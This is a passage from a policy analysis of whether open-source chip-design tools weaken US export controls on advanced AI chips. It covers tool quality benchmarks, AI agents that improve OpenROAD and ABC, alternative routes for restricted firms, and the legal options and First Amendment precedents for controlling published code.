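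They also replaced the commercial programs one at a time, on a version of aes spread over two stacked 45-nanometre dies. The circuit used 20.3 milliwatts when designed with the fully commercial flow and 46.3 with the fully open one. Replacing only the synthesis program with Yosys raised power use from 20.3 to 38.8 milliwatts, about 70% of the gap. Replacing only the placement program raised it from 20.3 to 22.5.

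So placement is close to commercial quality, at least on this circuit, and synthesis is the main weakness. This matters for a restricted company that still has an old commercial synthesis program. Commercial synthesis followed by OpenROAD for everything else produced a circuit that used 24.6 milliwatts, only 21% above the commercial result, although layout violations rose from 3 to 153.

Open tools trail commercial ones on older processes too, but there the difference matters less. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) compares the two on three blocks for physics experiments, using IHP's 130-nanometre kit. The open tools produced working digital designs at 50 MHz, but the commercial tools' designs were smaller and used less power. The paper recommends open tools for prototypes and teaching, and commercial tools for projects with strict limits on power or area.

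#### Timing

A design tool has to predict delays accurately as well as make the circuit fast. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (Ghose, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found reasonable agreement between OpenROAD's timing analysis and that of commercial tools. That is good enough for comparing early versions of a design, but less reassuring for a final check before an expensive production run, because an error of a few percent can mean that the chip doesn't work at its intended speed.

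The open tools' speed results are better than their area results. In the 7-nanometre test by Jiang and colleagues, the slowest path in Ibex missed its one-nanosecond target by about 8% with the open flow and 2% with the commercial one. The open version of jpeg met its target. A designer could often deal with a gap of this size by accepting a slightly slower clock.

#### Physical checks

Teams that lay out a chip with open tools often still use commercial tools for the final checks. *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2025) describes a small processor that Pragmatic Semiconductor made with a flexible, non-silicon process. The team used OpenROAD for the layout but needed commercial programs for the design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks, because the foundry's rule files had no open version. ETH Zurich's chip design course uses Yosys and OpenROAD,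 but according to Benini it kept proprietary tools for some of the final checks.

Open tools are catching up with commercial ones for manufacturing processes that have open design kits. In March 2026, the FOSSi Foundation (2026) announced a new flow for designing complete chips in LibreLane, which runs OpenROAD and other open programs. The flow adds the ring of connection pads around a chip and checks that each layer has the right density of material. It works with IHP's kits and GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre kit.

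A foundry that wanted a restricted customer's business could run the final checks with its own commercial tools. But a foundry that is also on the Entity List, as SMIC is, has the same trouble renewing those tools.

#### A usable kit

Open tools can also use confidential kits. OpenROAD's developers test their software with some, including a 12-nanometre kit from GlobalFoundries and a 16-nanometre kit from Intel. They can't distribute the files, but a designer with access to the same kit can write the necessary setup files. The main obstacle for the designer is getting a foundry to supply an advanced kit.

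Public kits that match a real factory are for much older processes. A January 2026 list that Baungarten-Leon reproduces on a blog has three kits at 130 or 180 nanometres and ICsprout55, a Chinese kit for a 55-nanometre process. Benini thinks an open kit between 65 and 28 nanometres would be "a game changer". A process in that range would still be several generations behind the one used for a leading AI chip.

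Liu (2026), in *The Future is Open (and AI-Assisted)*, reports that speakers at a July 2026 conference session announced a 2-nanometre nanosheet research kit for gate-all-around transistors. Because it is a research kit, it could help people develop tools for these transistors but not manufacture chips.

#### Ready-made blocks

AI accelerators also need circuits that general design tools don't create, especially the interface to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes Occamy, a 12-nanometre processor with 432 compute cores on two dies. Its logic design is open, but the team laid out the chip with Synopsys's Fusion Compiler and used memory interfaces from Rambus and standard cells from Arm. The memory interface takes up a quarter of each die.

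Even with these commercial parts, Occamy is far below the US limits for AI chips. Its peak speed is 0.876 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 0.876 × 64 = 56, compared with the main threshold of 4,800. Ogopogo, the 7-nanometre successor planned by the same team, would reach about 660. Scheffler and colleagues observe that the performance of open systems falls as more of their parts are open. In November 2026, *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows* still listed poor tools and the difficulty of using competitive kits as bottlenecks.

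Several of these projects show up in arguments about open tools as if they were equally strong evidence, so it helps to separate them:

| Project | Process | What open tools did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basilisk | 130 nm | The whole flow | Working chip |
| Flexible processor | Pragmatic's non-silicon process | Layout, but not the final checks | Working chip |
| SeyrITA | 22 nm | Synthesis and layout | Tapeout planned for early 2026 |
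| OpenROAD's 2020 test | 12 nm | Layout | Layout that passed checks |
| Tests by Jiang and colleagues | Academic 7 nm | Synthesis and layout | Computer files only |
| Occamy | 12 nm | Not the layout, which used Synopsys | Working chip |

None of them is a working chip at 22 nanometres or below whose layout was made with open tools. For a leading AI accelerator, the evidence supports Kleinhans's view that open tools don't yet matter much.

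### Other ways around the controls

A restricted company would compare open tools with its other options, and several of those are better for advanced chips.

#### Chinese commercial tools

China has many small EDA companies. Kleinhans cites estimates of 30 to 50 in 2022, including several founded by former Synopsys or Cadence employees. Empyrean, the largest, had 687 employees and revenue of $84 million in 2021, while Synopsys had more than 16,000 employees. Empyrean had a complete design flow only for analog chips and hoped to offer one for the most advanced logic chips by 2030.

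Chinese companies have also tried to acquire foreign technology. Giga-DA emerged from the collapse of two American EDA firms, and in 2022 the British government blocked UniVista from acquiring Pulsic, a British EDA firm.

Chinese EDA vendors may lack demanding customers more than anything else. TechNode (2025) argued that even a carefully developed tool is full of bugs until real customers use it, so the 2025 restriction could help these vendors while badly hurting Chinese chip designers. The restriction ended too soon to test this. More Chinese tools have appeared since, including two from Yunqifang, an affiliate of the equipment maker SiCarrier, according to Particle.news' *China's Yunqifang Unveils Two Domestic EDA Tools as Washington Threatens New Controls*. That article relies on a state-backed outlet and doesn't show how well the tools work.

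US vendors seem to be slowly losing market share in China. Kleinhans assumed that they had 80–90% of the market in 2021, and Xinhua put their share at more than 70% in 2025, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and Junusova also see a slow decline, but they consider shortages of skilled workers and enforcement problems bigger threats to the US design industry than Chinese customers replacing American products. Their sponsors include the EDA industry's trade group, which has an interest in selling to China. A warning about lost customers would have suited that group better, so their fairly relaxed view of Chinese substitution is more credible.

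#### Old and unlicensed copies

The best substitute is probably an old copy of a commercial tool, if the designer already has one. It has been debugged for years, and foundries wrote rule files for it. It also stays useful for longer if the designer's only available foundry can't move to a newer process, since there are fewer new rules to support. However, its licence key usually needs renewal.

A company willing to break the law can use a pirated copy of commercial design software, which the vendors' working group says keeps all its essential capabilities. Nobody outside these companies knows how many such copies are in use. A pirated copy of a leading synthesis program would be more useful for a 7-nanometre chip than Yosys is today.

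#### Design abroad

A Chinese company can also design chips in another country, for example through an office in Singapore, or use a tool that runs on someone else's server. Both give it current software, and an office abroad can also get vendor support. The 2025 letters may not have covered offices abroad, but rules based on ownership or headquarters can cover them.

| Substitute | Main advantage | Main problem for a leading AI chip |
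|---|---|---|
| Open tools | Legal, free and open to modification | Larger, less efficient layouts and little foundry support |
| Chinese commercial tools | Vendor support and ties to Chinese foundries | Gaps in the flow for advanced logic |
| Old licensed copies | Proven quality | Keys expire, and new processes need new versions |
| Unlicensed copies | Nearly full capability | Illegal, with no support or updates |
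| Design abroad | Current tools | Rules based on ownership or headquarters |

#### What open code adds

Open tools are most useful to companies that want to stay within the law and make fairly simple chips. They could design a motor controller or a sensor chip at 130 nanometres without any commercial tool, so a US restriction on 3D991 software wouldn't stop them. Controls on advanced computing aren't aimed at such chips, though some of these chips have military uses.

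For advanced chips, open code is probably more useful to Chinese tool vendors than to chip designers. A new vendor could reuse OpenROAD's file readers, database and timing analysis, and spend its money on the parts where its customers need better results. This would save years of routine work, but the vendor would still have to write the difficult parts and get a foundry's help to test them.

China doesn't depend entirely on American projects for open design tools. SemiWiki lists the Chinese iEDA project alongside OpenROAD and France's Coriolis, and raises the concern that the three duplicate each other's work. Chinese researchers also contribute to the American code. Three of the four researchers who wrote the comparison by Jiang and colleagues work at Fudan University in Shanghai. A city commission helped pay for their work, and they ran the experiments at a university centre named after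 Kunpeng and Ascend, Huawei's two lines of processors. They built their system on a research version of OpenROAD and published it, so American developers can use it too.

### AI agents that rewrite design tools

Synthesis is the weakest part of the open flow, and AI agents have already improved it. Yu and Ren (2026), in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, let agents rewrite ABC, the program that Yosys uses to simplify logic and choose cells. Their extended copy of ABC has 1.2 million lines of code. The agents repeated the same cycle many times:

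1. A planning agent studies the latest results and decides which part of ABC to change.
2. One of three coding agents edits that part. One handles the order of the optimisation steps, another simplifies logic, and the third chooses cells.
3. The system compiles the program and uses a formal proof to check that its output circuits still do what the originals did.
4. It runs a large set of test circuits through the new version with the academic 7-nanometre kit, keeps changes that help and undoes those that don't.

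The final version scored 8.3% better than the starting point on a measure that combines area and delay. The starting point was already better than ordinary ABC, because Yu and Ren had added techniques from earlier research. Ordinary ABC scored 1.21, the starting point 1.00 and the final version 0.917 (lower is better). So about two-thirds of the total gain came from combining existing human ideas in one program, and the rest came from the agents' own changes.

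The AI usage cost about $2,400, though the tests also needed 87 servers. The agents were good at refining methods that ABC already had, but their attempts at entirely new algorithms often crashed or gave wrong results. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed, so a repeat of the experiment could well do better.

Ghose, Jang and colleagues did similar work on OpenROAD at UC San Diego. Their system read the code and research papers, proposed changes, and tested them on complete layouts. One set of changes shortened the wires by about 2% on average across the 12 designs with comparable results, and by almost 6% in the best case, but lengthened them in two designs. A second set made four larger designs 1–10% faster when the target clock was very tight.

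A third set reduced power by 2–19% but made every design slower. The 7-nanometre Ibex processor used 19% less power and was only 3% slower, while the 7-nanometre encryption circuit used just 2% less power and was 10% slower.

Agents can also do design work that normally depends on expert judgment. In *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer*, Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026) had agents arrange the large memory blocks in two processor designs, using a 45-nanometre academic design kit. For both designs, the agents' layouts came closer to the timing targets than layouts from either of two commercial tools. On the smaller design, the slowest path missed its target by 81 picoseconds, compared with 144 for the better commercial tool. The agents' layouts had longer wires and used about the same power.

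This is the best sign so far that open tools with AI help could match commercial ones at some tasks, but it covers only one step on an old-generation kit. The three authors also say that no current agent can take a new idea, write it into the tools, run the full flow and judge whether it helped. They blame the surrounding systems more than the AI models, because tests are slow, agents don't retain earlier experiments for long, and it is hard to prove that a change to one part of the code hasn't broken another.

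#### What better agents would change

The measured gains are still small compared with the gap between open and commercial tools. Cutting the open flow's power on the 7-nanometre Ibex by 19% would reduce it from about 2.1 times the commercial figure to 1.7 times, though this is only a rough illustration because the two experiments used different settings. The trend matters more than any single result, because a tool that improves a little every few weeks for a few thousand dollars could catch up faster than human developers would expect.

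Kleinhans gives three reasons why the three big vendors are hard to challenge: research is expensive, engineers don't like learning new programs, and foundries prefer to work closely with a small number of suppliers. Agents directly reduce the cost of research, and they could make new programs easier to adopt by writing scripts and running the tools for the engineer. They help much less with foundries, because an agent can't test a router against a foundry's process without the foundry's data and can't make the foundry accept the result. Open Source For You, a trade magazine, similarly predicts that AI will produce a better open layer alongside commercial tools instead of replacing them.

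The commercial vendors can use agents too, and they have better data to train and test them on, including results from real factories. So the gap between open and commercial tools might not close even if open tools improve quickly. But for export controls, it also matters how good the open tools are in absolute terms. If a restricted company can design a good enough accelerator with a free tool, it may not mind that Synopsys has a better tool.

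Agents also make it less important whether anyone publishes the improvements, because a Chinese vendor can copy ABC and OpenROAD, run agents on them in Shanghai and keep the results. The public code and test circuits make this easier, but they are already on computers worldwide. Stopping new releases would slow such a vendor only to the extent that it relied on other people's future work.

### What the United States and its allies gain

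The US government paid for much of OpenROAD because it expected to benefit from it. DARPA backed the project with $17.2 million starting in 2018, according to UC San Diego's *Open-source Semiconductor Chip Design Tool Celebrates Success*. Kleinhans attributes the funding to the Defense Department's worries about its long-term ability to design its own chips. Military chips are often made in small numbers, so their design costs are harder to recover than those of a phone chip.

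American companies support the tools too. In August 2026, Google (2026) announced that it had joined the non-profit OpenROAD Initiative as a principal member, with a seat on its board. Samsung's AI Center supported the experiments with agents by Ghose, Jang and colleagues.

Universities use open tools to train engineers. ETH Zurich had 72 students in its 2025 course and planned to manufacture the five best designs, and students at the Technical University of Denmark designed a chip with an open design flow in spring 2026. If Reinsch and Junusova are right that a shortage of skilled people is among the main threats to the US chip design industry, then tools that let any student practise at home help with a bigger problem than the weakening of export controls they cause.

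Benini argues that commercial vendors also benefit, because small companies that start with free tools may later buy licences. That seems plausible for companies whose designs become more ambitious, but less so for those that stay on older processes, where the free tools may be all they need. Benini's group was part of a consortium seeking €20 million from the EU for open EDA, within a €50 million project, and he described similar efforts in the United States and China.

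Restrictions on commercial tools could also push skilled engineers toward alternatives. A Chinese engineer who can't rely on Cadence has a reason to learn Empyrean's tools or improve OpenROAD. The US would be better off if she improved OpenROAD and published her work, because American users would get it for free. If she switched to Empyrean, US vendors would lose a customer and face a stronger competitor. However, there is no sign that the 2025 restriction caused much of either.

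### Design software and computing power

Weakening a control on design software doesn't necessarily weaken control over computing power, because a design is useless without a factory that can make it. Kleinhans points out that Chinese foundries can't get the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines they need for processes more advanced than about 7 nanometres. An open optimiser for gate-all-around chips is therefore of little use to a Chinese designer unless a foreign foundry makes the chip, in which case the US rules on chips apply.

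Tool quality affects how much computing power a country gets from its factories. Suppose a restricted company can get a fixed number of advanced wafers each year. If its tools produce designs that need 60% more area for the same logic, each wafer holds only about 62% as many chips (1 ÷ 1.6). The true loss would be smaller because memory blocks don't grow in the same way, though larger chips are also more likely to contain a defect. The chips would also use more power, which would limit how many a data centre can run.

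Controls on good design tools can therefore reduce computing power even when everyone has free ones, and the effect is largest when advanced wafers are scarce. If AI agents closed the gap between open and commercial tools, a company that relied on open tools could make up to 1.6 times as many chips from the same wafers. A company that already used an old or unlicensed copy of a commercial tool would gain much less.

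Even the larger gain would happen only once. To keep increasing its output, the company would need more wafers or a better process, and both depend on manufacturing equipment. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting US lead, and wants the government to combine narrow restrictions with steady investment in research. On that view, the United States could lose more by neglecting open tools than by sharing them.

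## Could the United States bring open design software under control?

The United States could bring open design software under the EAR by adding an exception to the definition of "published". BIS already has two such exceptions, for encryption software and for files for making guns. A third exception would be easy to write, but BIS couldn't recall the copies people already have, and courts might strike down part of the exception as a restriction on speech.

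No bill or BIS proposal seems to target open EDA as of December 2026. In the summary of its November 2026 rule, BIS mentions neither design software nor the definition of "published". But BIS could act quickly. The November rule took effect on the day of publication, and BIS is taking comments on it afterwards, until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. By contrast, the rule that created the firearm exception took 20 months from proposal to final text and drew nearly 3,000 comments.

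### The two existing exceptions

#### Encryption code

The encryption exception leaves most published encryption software uncontrolled. Section 734.7(b) keeps encryption software, which is classified under entry 5D002, subject to the EAR even after publication. But under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, publicly available source code in that entry is not subject to the EAR. A compiled 5D002 program is also outside the EAR if its source code meets the same conditions.

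Developers have to send an email first only if their code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. The email gives BIS and a second government office the web address of the code, or a copy. Developers who post the code online have to write again if the address changes, but not after each update. BIS's guidance page still describes the email as a condition for all public encryption source code, which is broader than the regulation.

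Under the regulation, BIS treats encryption software differently from other software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information," not because of the ideas its code conveys. BIS could make the same argument about EDA software, since a routing tool lays out a chip whether or not anybody reads its source code.

#### Gun files

The firearm exception is narrower but much stricter. It covers software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, when someone posts it online in a format ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool, such as G-code (a list of movements for the machine). International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) explains that since 26 May 2021, BIS has treated such a posting as a worldwide release, which needs a licence.

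*Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020) justified the exception on national security and foreign policy grounds. The agency added that people may still freely communicate ideas about the software, and that it doesn't regulate transfers between US persons inside the country. A website can therefore keep serving them if it screens out everyone else, but an open-source project that did so would lose its published status.

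The closest equivalent to a gun file in chip design is the finished layout. A GDSII file goes to the mask maker much as G-code goes to the milling machine. OpenROAD is more like the drawing program used to design the gun, which the firearm exception doesn't cover. If BIS copied the firearm wording, the rule would cover published layouts for advanced chips but not the design tools.

### What a third exception would have to say

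If BIS wanted to control an open version of the nanosheet timing optimiser described earlier, the shortest amendment would keep 3D006 software subject to the EAR after publication. BIS would then have to settle several questions.

BIS would have to decide which entries to list. An exception for 3D006 would carry over the uncertainty about what "specially designed" means, and it would leave out general tools such as Yosys and OpenROAD unless BIS also listed 3D991. Ordinary Chinese companies can receive 3D991 software without a licence, but a project that posts code on a public website can't tell whether an ordinary company or Huawei is downloading it, or whether a visitor is in Shanghai or in Tehran using a foreign connection. If BIS treated posting as a release to every destination, as it does for gun files, even the mildest control would force projects to get a licence or take their code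 offline.

BIS would also have to decide whether to control source code, binaries and printed code. The encryption rules of the 1990s controlled a program on a floppy disk but not the same program in a book, though the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. The distinction between disk and print would be even harder to defend now that phones can turn a printed page into text.

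BIS would also need to address the exclusion for fundamental research, because it depends on the researchers' intention to publish. If the exclusion were left unchanged, a university team might be free to share a draft optimiser with a colleague in Beijing because they planned to publish it, but then need a licence to publish it.

Finally, BIS could require a licence or just a notice. BIS would learn what software exists from an emailed notice like the one for non-standard cryptography, and sending it would take developers very little effort, but it wouldn't stop anyone from getting the code.

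#### Copies already in circulation

Defense Distributed, an American group that publishes gun files, took its first files offline in 2013 at the State Department's request. Copies were still on The Pirate Bay and similar sites three years later, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). Open design tools have spread in the same way, except that their licences expressly allow copying.

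An amendment could make old releases subject to the EAR again because of their US origin. A company in Shanghai might then legally need a licence to pass its copy of a US-made optimiser to a listed company nearby, but BIS would have almost no way of finding out if it did so without one. Developers abroad could also keep improving the last free version, and their own additions would be foreign code. The amendment would therefore matter mainly for code not yet released.

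### Is design code speech?

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which require permission before publication. A licence requirement for posting source code looks like a prior restraint if the code is speech. The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether it is. Several federal appeals courts have considered the question, but each court's rulings bind only the lower federal courts in its own region, or circuit.

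#### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption method. He described it in a paper and in source code, and later in a set of English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them, it said he needed one for all three, though it later dropped its objection to the paper. Bernstein sued, and his case became a challenge to the EAR when authority over non-military encryption moved to the Commerce Department in 1996.

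In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein. They found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech. They held it unlawful because officials had unlimited discretion. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but referred applications had no deadline, and an applicant who lost couldn't go to court. The majority called its holding narrow and accepted that much software isn't expressive. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that encryption source code is mainly a tool and that most people who want it have no interest in its ideas.

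The ruling for Bernstein stood for less than five months before a majority of the circuit's judges voted to rehear the case. Their order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew the opinion. The government then revised the encryption rules in January 2000. According to Post (2000), the court dismissed the appeal in April and sent the case back without a new ruling. The appeals court's opinion isn't binding anywhere, although people often cite *Bernstein* as having established that code is speech.

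*Junger* is less famous but legally stronger. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show how computers work. BIS's predecessor classified four of his five programs under 5D002. It allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook but required a licence for an electronic copy if it contained such code.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court considered what the code does at a later stage, when deciding whether the government's reasons justify the restriction. Under this test, intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but it sent the case back for review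 under the amended rules without deciding whether they were lawful.

#### The gun files

The State Department controlled gun files before BIS did, and it took about two years to decide whether Defense Distributed needed a licence for the files the group had taken down. The group sued, and in 2016 a Fifth Circuit panel voted 2–1 not to suspend the rule while the case continued. The majority reasoned that if this decision was wrong, it would violate the group's rights temporarily, but files posted in the meantime would stay online "essentially forever". They took no position on whether the files were speech. Judge Jones, dissenting, thought the rule was plainly a prior restraint. She pointed out that in nearly forty years of munitions export controls, the department had never before acted against anyone for posting files on the internet.

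The department eventually settled. Several states then sued to keep the files offline and won an injunction from the Western District of Washington in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2018). Another injunction delayed BIS's firearm exception until an appeals court lifted that injunction in April 2021, according to Thompson Hine's *Transfer of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021). None of these rulings decided whether the exception violates the First Amendment.

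In the most important recent decision, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed's challenge to a 2018 New Jersey law. The law made it a crime to give digital instructions for 3D-printing a gun to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. It rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of source code to a musical score, because a score can't carry out a task just by existing.

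Under the new test, a judge looks at what kind of code is at issue, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it conveys. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain these things. The court left open whether design and manufacturing files for guns could pass the test.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concludes that the Third Circuit's ruling improves software companies' chances of protection, depending on how expressive a judge thinks their code is. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) welcomes the same ruling as support for gun regulation. Everytown's lawyers had backed New Jersey in the case.

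The Supreme Court could still review the ruling. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked it to decide whether communicative code is covered automatically or only with further signs of expression. New Jersey first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response and the state filed one on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). As of 2 December, the Court hadn't announced whether it would hear the case.

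#### How far the cases carry over to EDA

An EDA researcher who posts a new routing algorithm is in much the same position as Bernstein. The code states the method exactly, and other researchers can run it to check the results. But Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything, because Bernstein had left out a necessary component. OpenROAD is a complete working tool, and many of its users download it to lay out a chip without reading the source. Judge Nelson's objection therefore applies more strongly to OpenROAD than to Snuffle.

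The answer under the Third Circuit's test probably depends on what a project releases:

| Release | Likely strength of a First Amendment claim |
|---|---|
| Source code of a new algorithm, posted with a paper | Strong, since researchers read and criticise it |
| The whole OpenROAD repository | Mixed, since developers discuss the code but many users only run it |
| A compiled program | Weak, unless people study it in that form |
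| A GDSII layout | Uncertain, since the court left similar files open |

A developer would have a stronger case in the Sixth Circuit, which includes Michigan and Ohio, because federal trial courts there must treat source code as protected speech. OpenROAD's main developers are in San Diego, in the Ninth Circuit, where the question remains open because the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn.

Code that is protected as speech can still be regulated. The government could cite *Corley*, a 2001 case that the Third Circuit discusses at length. In that case, the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a law against distributing it because the law was aimed at what the program did. BIS could also avoid some of the faults in the old encryption rules by setting firm deadlines and letting applicants go to court.

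The government would find it harder to show that the rule reduces a real harm, because the tools are already abroad and restricted companies may have old or pirated commercial software that is better than them. It would have a stronger case for controlling a new optimiser that did something no available program could. A notice requirement would probably survive a challenge, and a licence requirement for binaries might. A licence requirement for source code that researchers publish with their papers would be the most likely to fail.

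### Two recent precedents

#### AI model weights

In January 2025, BIS created an entry, 4E091, for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced AI models. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system mainly for AI chips. It did not cover published weights, so a company could remove its model from control by publishing the weights, much as a vendor can by publishing a 3D006 tool.

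BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions removed and attributes the 2025 reversal to protests from industry and allied governments about the rule as a whole. The rescission therefore doesn't show that BIS rejected controls on weights in particular. Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, so it also doesn't show whether such controls work. The precedent is useful because BIS left published weights uncontrolled even as it extended export controls to a new and purely digital item.

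#### RISC-V

RISC-V is an open instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor understands. Ibex and Basilisk use it. From 2023, some members of Congress called for limits on American work on RISC-V because they thought it helped China escape its dependence on US-controlled technology. The Commerce Department responded by reviewing the risks. No restriction seems to have followed, and BIS doesn't mention RISC-V in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

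Because the RISC-V specification is a public document, lawmakers could withhold only Americans' future participation. The same is true of open EDA, but participation may matter more there because a layout tool needs constant repairs and new features, while a specification can stay unchanged for years. Losing its American maintainers would hurt OpenROAD more than losing American committee members would hurt a finished instruction set.

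### Options for changing the law

| Option | Reach | Enforceability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the definition of "published" | New releases of US code | Good against US websites, poor against copies abroad | Less open research, and years of litigation |
| Limit what US persons may do | Americans everywhere, but no one else abroad | Moderate, since public contributions are visible but names can be false | Americans lose influence over the tools |
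| Attach conditions to public funding | Funded teams only | Good, through contracts | Slower work and possible loss of the research exclusion |
| Leave open code alone and control fabrication | Advanced chips, whatever tools their designers used | Good where foundries need US equipment and customers, poor inside China | Delays for small chip designers |

#### Amending the definition

The best argument for controlling open code is that publication is permanent. A mistaken delay in releasing a gate-all-around optimiser would set researchers back some months, but BIS could not reverse a mistaken release. The Fifth Circuit reasoned the same way about gun files, and the argument is stronger for design tools now that AI agents can improve public code cheaply. Supporters can add that a rule limited to 3D006 would hardly affect anyone today, so it is better to write one now, before a project depends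 on such code.

Opponents can answer that the rule would make an American professor apply for a licence but wouldn't stop a laboratory in Shanghai from working on the code it already has. Each would lose access to the other's future improvements, and Chinese researchers already contribute useful work to these tools. Because Wassenaar exempts public software, other countries probably wouldn't adopt the rule, and the same optimiser could legally appear on a German website.

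AI agents also weaken the case for controlling code, because they can read research papers and turn the ideas into working code. BIS's firearm rule controls only the machine-ready file and does not control the ideas behind it. That made sense when turning a description into a working product took skill and time. If an agent can write the optimiser from a published paper in a few days, a control on the code alone delays a restricted company by a few days. BIS could extend the control to papers, but that would restrict ordinary scientific speech, where the constitutional objection is strongest.

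#### Limiting US persons

BIS could instead require Americans to get a licence before working on open tools with Chinese organisations. It could do this by narrowing the exemption for published software in Section 744.6. Supporters would say that this targets skilled help, which is scarcer than code, and leaves everyone free to download what is public. It also wouldn't require BIS to recall software that is already public.

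"Working with" someone is hard to define on a public repository. An American who merges a Chinese engineer's bug fix is working with him in some sense, and so is one who answers his question in a forum. Many volunteers would leave the project rather than risk a violation. The project would continue without them, and its remaining maintainers would be less likely to follow American priorities. A licence requirement for explaining code in public would also face much the same constitutional objections as one for posting it.

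#### Conditions on funding

Agencies such as DARPA could require the teams they fund to submit gate-all-around features for review before release. This is the easiest option because it needs no change to the EAR, the agency knows whom it is funding, and researchers who dislike the terms can refuse the money. The agency could also judge each feature on its merits, which a control-list entry doesn't allow.

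The option reaches only the code that the government pays for. Google and Samsung also support this work, and Chinese institutions fund their own. A right to block publication could also make a team lose the fundamental research exclusion, which is a large loss for the sake of a small feature.

#### Controlling fabrication

The last option is roughly the current policy. BIS restricts advanced chips and the machines that make them, but not published tools. A company that can copy a design program in seconds still can't copy a lithography machine, and only a few foundries can make the most advanced chips. The November 2026 changes for chip designers follow this approach.

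Critics can fairly say that controlling only fabrication leaves a single line of defence. If a Chinese foundry gets enough good machines, better design tools will help it produce more computing power from the same wafers, and BIS will have given up its chance to slow the spread of those tools. The approach also creates burdens, especially for small designers in countries such as Singapore.

Fabrication controls are the better choice for now, because no open tool yet gives a restricted company anything that its existing commercial software doesn't. If a project were about to release a gate-all-around tool that did, BIS would have reason to consider a narrow exception for that kind of code, but it would have to act before the release.
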